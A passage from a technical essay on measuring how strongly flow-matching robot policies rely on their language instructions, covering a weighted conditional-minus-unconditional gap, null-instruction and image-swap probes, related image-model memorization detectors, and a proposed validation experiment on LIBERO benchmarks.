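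A developer could save computation by recording the gap while the policy generates a chunk. *RFMI* (Wang, Franzese and colleagues, 2025) does this for images. If the policy's predictions are exact, the noisy actions that arise during generation have the same distribution as those from step 3. However, ten sampling steps are too coarse for fine effects, and would give 0.76 nats for the 1 cm shift instead of 2. To include low noise levels, *RFMI* draws flow times more often where the weight is large, up to a cutoff, because uniform draws give an estimate with unbounded variance.

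The actions should stay in the scaled units the network was trained on, because the noise has unit variance in those units. The identity would not hold if the gap were converted to centimeters before squaring. The squared gap is a sum over the numbers in the chunk, and this sum should leave out padding and dimensions that never change. A developer can also report separate totals for the arm and the gripper, much as Kong and colleagues split the information in an image by pixel.

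Step 6 gives a noise floor. A paraphrase doesn't change the task, so any gap between the two wordings shows how strongly the policy reacts to wording alone. If the null instruction gives 0.20 nats and the paraphrase 0.15, most of the measured gap may come from wording rather than the task. If the comparison uses a separate vision-only policy, a second copy trained from a different random seed gives a floor for the differences between networks. It is better to report the floor alongside D than to subtract it, because the errors don't necessarily add.

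### Related measures in images and robotics

Image researchers have used such quantities to study how much a model depends on its prompt. Kong and colleagues removed single words from captions and regenerated the images. The amount of information a word added to the rest of the caption predicted the size of the change better than the model's attention to that word. In an image of a woman in a hospital, for example, "bed" added little information, and removing it changed nothing. Removing low-information words reliably had little effect, but removing high-information words sometimes caused large changes all over the image.

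Wang and colleagues estimated the information between prompts and images in Stable Diffusion 3.5, a flow-matching image model, and fine-tuned it on its own highest-scoring images. The share of correctly rendered shapes rose from 58.0% to 61.8%. Their formula replaces the squared gap with the product v_cond · (v_cond − v_uncond). The two are equal when averaged over all prompts, but not necessarily for an individual prompt. For "pick up the right cup", the product averages −0.16 at pure noise, where the squared gap is +0.16. A test of individual instructions should therefore use the squared gap.

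*FlowEval* (Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a pretrained robot policy fits a new setting before any fine-tuning. It starts from pure noise, takes the policy's velocity at an early sampling step and compares it with ε − A for a successful demonstration, using squared error or cosine similarity. Starting from pure noise instead of noisy demonstrated actions cut the variance of the error from more than 3 to about 0.5 on four real-robot tasks. For π0.5, one early step separated tasks almost as well as the best step.

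FlowEval's scores clearly separated settings that were in a model's pretraining data from settings that were not. Its prediction of how much a policy gains from more demonstrations is less convincing. On 17 simulated tasks, π0.5 gained more where its initial fit was better, but GR00T-N1.5 gained more where its fit was worse. The relationship for π0.5 also weakened by about 45% and lost statistical significance once Zhang and colleagues accounted for success after the first 50 demonstrations. The metric failed on demonstrations whose actions Zhang and colleagues had reconstructed from recorded positions. Those actions were so close to standing still that predicting no movement gave a lower error than the model's own predictions.

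FlowEval always includes the instruction, so a policy that ignores language can score well wherever the scene reveals the task. Computing the error without the instruction as well would measure how much the instruction reduces it. For a demonstration that takes the right cup, the two-cup policy's squared error at pure noise is 3.24 without the instruction and 1.96 with it, a reduction of 1.28. For one that takes the left cup, the error rises by 0.32. Weighted by how often the policy takes each cup with the instruction, the average reduction is 0.16, which equals the squared gap. Unlike the squared gap, the reduction for a demonstration can be negative, so it shows whether the instruction helps or hurts. However, it requires demonstrations, and Kong and colleagues found that this kind of estimate varies more.

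Lian and colleagues reported training losses on real-robot data of 0.13 without language and 0.08 with it, which allow a rough version of this calculation. If both policies had reached their lowest possible loss, the difference of 0.05 would be the average squared gap per action number, without the weight (1 − τ)/τ. This difference describes the data more than either policy, since the two networks were trained separately.

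Other robotics work uses the gap to change a policy's behavior. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* calls the conditional-minus-unconditional difference a "Pure Semantic Signal" and amplifies it. LangForce builds its training objective on the corresponding likelihood ratio. None of these works integrates the squared gap over noise levels to measure how much a robot policy relies on its instruction, and that use of the identity appears to be new.

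## Checking that the gap reflects reliance on the instruction

The weighted integral D can be low for a policy that follows instructions and high for one that does the wrong thing. Most of the causes can be checked with only a few extra predictions from the same recorded images, but testing whether D predicts what a robot does under counterfactual instructions requires trials.

### When the scene already settles the task

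In the two-cup example, a fully obedient policy scores 0.105 nats when told to take the usual left cup. The neglectful policy scores higher, 0.154 nats, when told to take the rare right cup, even though it does so in only 30% of trials. A developer should therefore compare policies on the same instructions in the same scenes, and include counterfactual instructions.

Real policies show the same effect. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, built a gate meant to stop a robot from moving when nobody has requested a task. The gate generates the first action chunk twice from the same noise, once with the instruction and once with empty text, and keeps the arm still if the two chunks nearly match. On LIBERO-Goal, it worked for five of six policies. π0.5 normally completed 96.0% of the tasks, but the gate blocked 22.0% of its ordinary instructions, mostly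 in three tasks. One of the three was the task that π0.5 performs most often without an instruction, so there the policy did the requested task even though the gap was small.

Gaps also shrink as an episode goes on. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 and compared the action chunks it produced from the same image under different instructions. At the start of an episode, 11.1% of the pairs differed by no more than the gate's threshold for random variation. By step 75, when the gripper had usually touched something, 94.6% did. An average over whole episodes will therefore mostly cover moments when the instruction no longer matters.

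### An unfamiliar null instruction

If a policy never trained on empty text, part of its gap may arise because that input is unfamiliar. Jang and colleagues tested their six policies with empty text, "do something" and "xxx", and checked after every step whether the robot had completed any of LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks. The table gives the percentage of 200 episodes in which the robot completed a task. Evo-1 is another small VLA.

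| Policy | Ordinary instruction | Empty | "Do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 94.0 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, official | 96.5 | 43.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 86.5 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 68.0 | 64.5 |

Every policy moved in all of these episodes. A standard evaluation counts only the task scheduled for the episode, so it would have left out most of this activity. With empty text, π0.5 completed the scheduled task in 9.0% of episodes but completed some task in 94.0%.

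Without a specific instruction, SmolVLA moved but rarely completed a task. With empty text, its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes, but it completed a task in only five. With "do something", it touched nothing in 153 episodes, although the arm typically traveled about 40 cm. Part of SmolVLA's gap therefore probably reflects the difference between competent and aimless movement. It was also the weakest policy with ordinary instructions, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation.

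The unconditional prediction used in D must also average over the scene's tasks, so competent behavior without an instruction isn't enough. LIBERO-Goal has the same number of demonstrations for each of its ten tasks, so a policy that had learned this average would perform each task in about 20 of 200 episodes. With empty text, π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 episodes and on the stove in 28. If those rates describe its unconditional behavior, following the instruction every time would score ln(200/119) = 0.52 nats for the plate and ln(200/28) = 1.97 for the stove. If π0.5 had learned the average, the score would be ln 10 = 2.30 for both.

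Training can make the gap much larger still. Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 to hold still when the instruction was empty, neutral or random text, and substituted such text in 15% of training samples. Three policies trained this way completed no task in 1,800 episodes with these inputs. With ordinary instructions they succeeded in 91.5 to 95.0% of episodes, compared with 92.5% for a policy trained without the substitutions. For any ordinary instruction, their language gap would include the whole difference between moving and holding still, even though they followed instructions no better than that policy. Guidance that used such text as the null instruction would mostly amplify movement.

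One quick precaution is to log the text that reaches the network, which may differ from what the developer entered. For example, LeRobot by default replaces an empty instruction for GR00T N1.7 with "Perform the task." Another is to try several meaningless inputs. In the fine-tuned GR00T, "xxx" nearly always produced the same first chunk as empty text, apart from random variation. In π0.5, "xxx" and empty text produced clearly different first chunks in 34.0% of episodes, so the measured gap would depend on which meaningless text the developer picked.

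A stronger check is to replace the null instruction with another real instruction for the same scene, keeping the images, noisy action and flow time unchanged, so that both inputs resemble the training data. In a closed-loop version of this swap, the two GR00T policies completed the newly instructed task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes, compared with 3.0% and 5.0% when given empty text.

The effect of swapping one instruction for another is hard to interpret in nats, because a policy that follows instructions may behave in ways that don't overlap at all under the two. If one instruction always leads to the left cup and the other to the right, D is 32 nats even when the integral stops at τ = 0.2. The distance between finished action chunks, or the change in target choice, is easier to interpret.

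### Large gaps from memorized responses

Researchers in image generation have used an unusually large gap to detect memorization, which is when a model reproduces a training picture almost exactly from its caption. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, noticed that such a caption produces the same picture whatever the starting noise, which suggests that the text has an unusually strong effect. Their detector averages the size of the gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions over the sampling steps and flags a prompt when the average is high.

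They tested it on Stable Diffusion v1 with 500 memorized prompts and 2,000 that they assumed were not memorized. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the 2,000, the method detected 76.0% of the memorized prompts using one sampling step for one image, which took about 0.2 seconds. With ten steps for each of 32 images, it detected 98.8%. A method that compares 32 finished images with one another detected 53.0% and took 79 seconds.

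*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains why this succeeds. When the training loss on a caption and its picture is low enough, the conditional prediction can match the picture from the first step, while the unconditional prediction is still close to the average of all training images. The gap is then large, and guidance multiplies it. In later steps, the prompt also influences the unconditional prediction indirectly, because both predictions start from a noisy image that earlier guided steps have moved toward the picture.

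As a result, the gap tends to peak early and then close, as it does in the two-cup policy. At pure noise, the instruction raises the policy's probability of the right cup by 0.20. As the noisy action moves to the right, this difference grows to about 0.33, then falls to zero once both predictions give the right cup a probability of 1. The difference is also zero when both give it a probability of 0. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that agreement between the predictions doesn't show what they agree on.

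*Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) argues that detectors based only on the size of the gap fail at low noise. Its detector also uses the angle between the conditional and unconditional scores.

When an image model reproduces a training picture, the large gap correctly reflects the model's heavy reliance on its prompt. The gap measures how strongly the text determines the output, which may still be memorized. Robot policies can reproduce movements in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that changed instructions made π0.5 carry out other tasks from its training, which D would count as reliance on language.

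Checking for this requires a direction as well as a size. Let A* be an action chunk that reaches the named object, taken from a demonstration or a motion planner. The share of the way that the instruction moves the expected action toward A* is

s = ⟨Â_cond − Â_uncond, A* − Â_uncond⟩ / ‖A* − Â_uncond‖²

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. The score is 1 if the instruction moves the expected action all the way to A*, 0 if it brings it no closer, and negative if it moves it away. For "pick up the right cup" at pure noise, the neglectful policy scores 0.4/1.8 = 0.22.

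The developer then moves the object, finds a new A* and repeats the calculation. The score s should stay about the same if the policy locates the object in the image, and drop or become negative if the policy has memorized a movement. The score is unreliable when A* is close to what the policy would do anyway, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### Holding the instruction fixed and changing the image

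Another way to test reliance on language is to change the image instead of the instruction. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a flow-matching VLA on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target", then removed or replaced the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's joint state fixed. The table shows how often the predicted movement went in the instructed direction across 100 cases, and its average cosine similarity to the demonstrated movement.

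| Image | Instructed direction (%) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The one recorded with the instruction | 98 | 0.95 |
| Removed | 63 | 0.16 |
| Another image of the same scene | 66 | 0.37 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35 | 0.03 |

The policy seems to follow instructions almost perfectly when given its usual image, but it goes the wrong way in 65% of cases when given an image from the opposite movement. Lin and colleagues conclude that standard training does not firmly connect actions to language.

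The figures also allow a rough comparison of the effects of the instruction and the image, if "up" and "down" behave alike. With an image from an upward movement, the policy moves up in 98% of cases when the instruction is "up" and in 65% when it is "down", a difference of 33 percentage points. With the instruction fixed at "up", switching to an image from a downward movement lowers upward movements from 98% to 35%, a difference of 63 points. The instruction's effect may be even smaller, because the joint state stayed paired with the instruction and may also have revealed the direction.

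An instruction swap should therefore keep the image fixed. When the instruction and image changed together, movements for different directions were 2.35 times as far apart as movements for the same direction. In the other three conditions the ratio was between 1.03 and 1.13, so the instructions hardly separated the movements.

The probe has the same weakness as an empty instruction, since a missing image, or one that contradicts the joint state, is unlike the network's training data. The policy was also small and trained only for this diagnosis. Some dependence on the image is desirable, because a robot can't find a cup without seeing it. The probe suits instructions that specify a direction outright, since the image shouldn't reverse that direction.

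### Scaling by the spread across random seeds

Distances between action chunks are hard to compare between policies, because some policies vary much more than others from one noise sample to the next. Dividing by that variation gives a ratio without units:

R = (average distance between chunks for two instructions, same noise) / (average distance between chunks for one instruction, different noise)

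*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen et al., 2026) applies this kind of scaling to Motus, a model that predicts future video together with the robot's actions, to compare the instruction's effects on the video and on the actions. The paper uses 87 contrast sets, each with one image and instructions that differ in one word, and runs every instruction with the same eight noise samples. A permutation test showed that the instruction changed the pattern of behavior in only six sets, all of which involved spatial references or the choice of arm. In those six, the scaled effect on the actions was 1.7 to 5.0 times the effect on the video.

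The denominator matters because random variation differs widely between policies. Jang and colleagues measured it as the median distance between chunks generated for the same instruction, after standardizing each action dimension. It ranged from 0.127 for Fast-WAM to 1.549 for SmolVLA, and was 0.591 for their fine-tuned GR00T. GR00T's chunk for an ordinary instruction was 2.670 away from its chunk for empty text, about 4.5 times the random variation, while its chunk for "do something" was only 0.227 away.

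R can detect an effect but is a poor measure of its size. Giving the instruction to the neglectful two-cup policy shifts its chunks by 4 cm on average, and its chunks for that instruction differ from one another by 8.4 cm on average, so R is about 0.5. For an obedient policy, the shift is 18 cm. If its grasps scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, its chunks differ by about 0.56 cm and R is 32. The obedient policy has both a larger numerator and a smaller denominator, so it is better to report both distances alongside the ratio.

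### Information that a policy contains but does not use

Looking for the instruction inside the network, for example by training a small classifier to read the named object from the policy's features, can mislead because features can change with the instruction yet have little effect on the action. In Motus, the instruction enters through a text encoder that feeds the video stream and through a vision-language model. Changing one word altered the vision-language model's features at image positions by 9 to 17%, and the action stream gave that model's features 61% of its attention. Yet when Ji and colleagues changed the word only in the vision-language model, the action moved at most about 5% of the way toward the other instruction's action. Changing it only in the text encoder moved the action essentially all the way. They measured this with the same projection as s, on four of the six responsive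 pairs.

The language gap has an advantage over such classifiers because it compares predicted actions. But a small gap doesn't prove that the network lacks usable information about the instruction. In OpenWAM, another model that predicts video and actions, Ji and colleagues isolated the part of the features that changes with the instruction. They multiplied that part by 32 and added it at one layer, using simulator masks to find the named object. Completions of counterfactual tasks rose from 5 to 70 out of 132 without retraining. They explain this as a weak instruction signal competing with a stronger learned preference for the usual object.

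They then trained the model to mark the named object in its first image, without new action demonstrations. OpenWAM's grounding rate on LIBERO-CF rose from 14.4% to 90.3%, and its success rate from 5.1% to 65.1%. Many of the labels came from the benchmark's own scenes, which inflates the averages. When the researchers withheld the labels for some scenes, the retrained model still succeeded in 49.6% of trials in those scenes. OpenWAM could evidently learn to use the instruction far better than it originally did, so a low D doesn't establish a limit on what training could achieve.

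### Does the gap predict grounding?

For D to be useful, policies and instructions with larger gaps should have higher grounding rates when the instruction conflicts with the scene's usual task. Ji and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing their classifier's accuracy with OpenWAM's success on 36 instructions in 15 scenes, with 20 trials each. They tested OpenWAM before and after it was trained on counterfactual demonstrations. Pooled over both versions, an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy multiplied the odds of success by 4.16. After they controlled for version, the factor fell to 2.96, with a 95% interval from about 1.03 to 8.6. The amount of attention on the words that distinguish the instructions, another plausible measure, had a correlation of −0.01 with success.

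A validation of the gap could follow the same plan on a larger scale:

1. Fine-tune copies of one flow-matching policy with language dropout rates of 0, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2. Use ordinary LIBERO data for half of them and data with several tasks per scene for the rest. With three random seeds per setting, this gives 24 policies.
2. Take the 50 LIBERO-CF tasks and the 40 tasks from LangGap, a related benchmark, that name a different object to pick up. Before any trials, compute D, the distance under an instruction swap and the projection s for every policy and instruction.
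3. Run each policy 20 times per instruction at w = 1 and record the grounding rate. This takes 43,200 simulated trials.
4. Repeat some of the tasks with the usual object removed, to find out whether the policy can reach the named object at all.
5. Estimate how grounding depends on each measure within a policy and between policies. Resample whole scenes to get the intervals.

An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 within one policy requires about 85 independent tasks, so 90 tasks are barely enough. They may not be enough if tasks in the same scene behave alike, since they would then amount to fewer than 90 independent tasks. The 24 policies together provide more evidence.

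At a dropout rate of 0, the null instruction is unfamiliar to the policy, which can inflate D. Dropout makes it familiar but may also weaken instruction following, as it seems to have done when Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with it. D and instruction following could therefore fall together as the dropout rate rises, even if D measured only how unfamiliar the null instruction is. The swap would reveal this because it doesn't use the null instruction.

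It would count against D if, within a policy, the robot were no more likely to reach the named object on instructions with larger gaps, or if D could not rank policies. A reasonable standard for ranking, fixed before the trials, is that D should correctly order at least two thirds of the policy pairs whose grounding rates differ by ten points or more, since guessing would correctly order half. If the swap met this standard and D did not, the null instruction would probably be the cause. If only s met it, the policies would be responding to language in the wrong direction.

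D will probably fail to measure instruction following on some tasks. In familiar LIBERO-Object scenes, for example, π0 responds to a new object name by reaching for the place where that object stood in training, so its gap should be large and its grounding rate close to zero. The validation should include such tasks, because without them D could appear to measure instruction following when it only measures how strongly a policy reacts to words.
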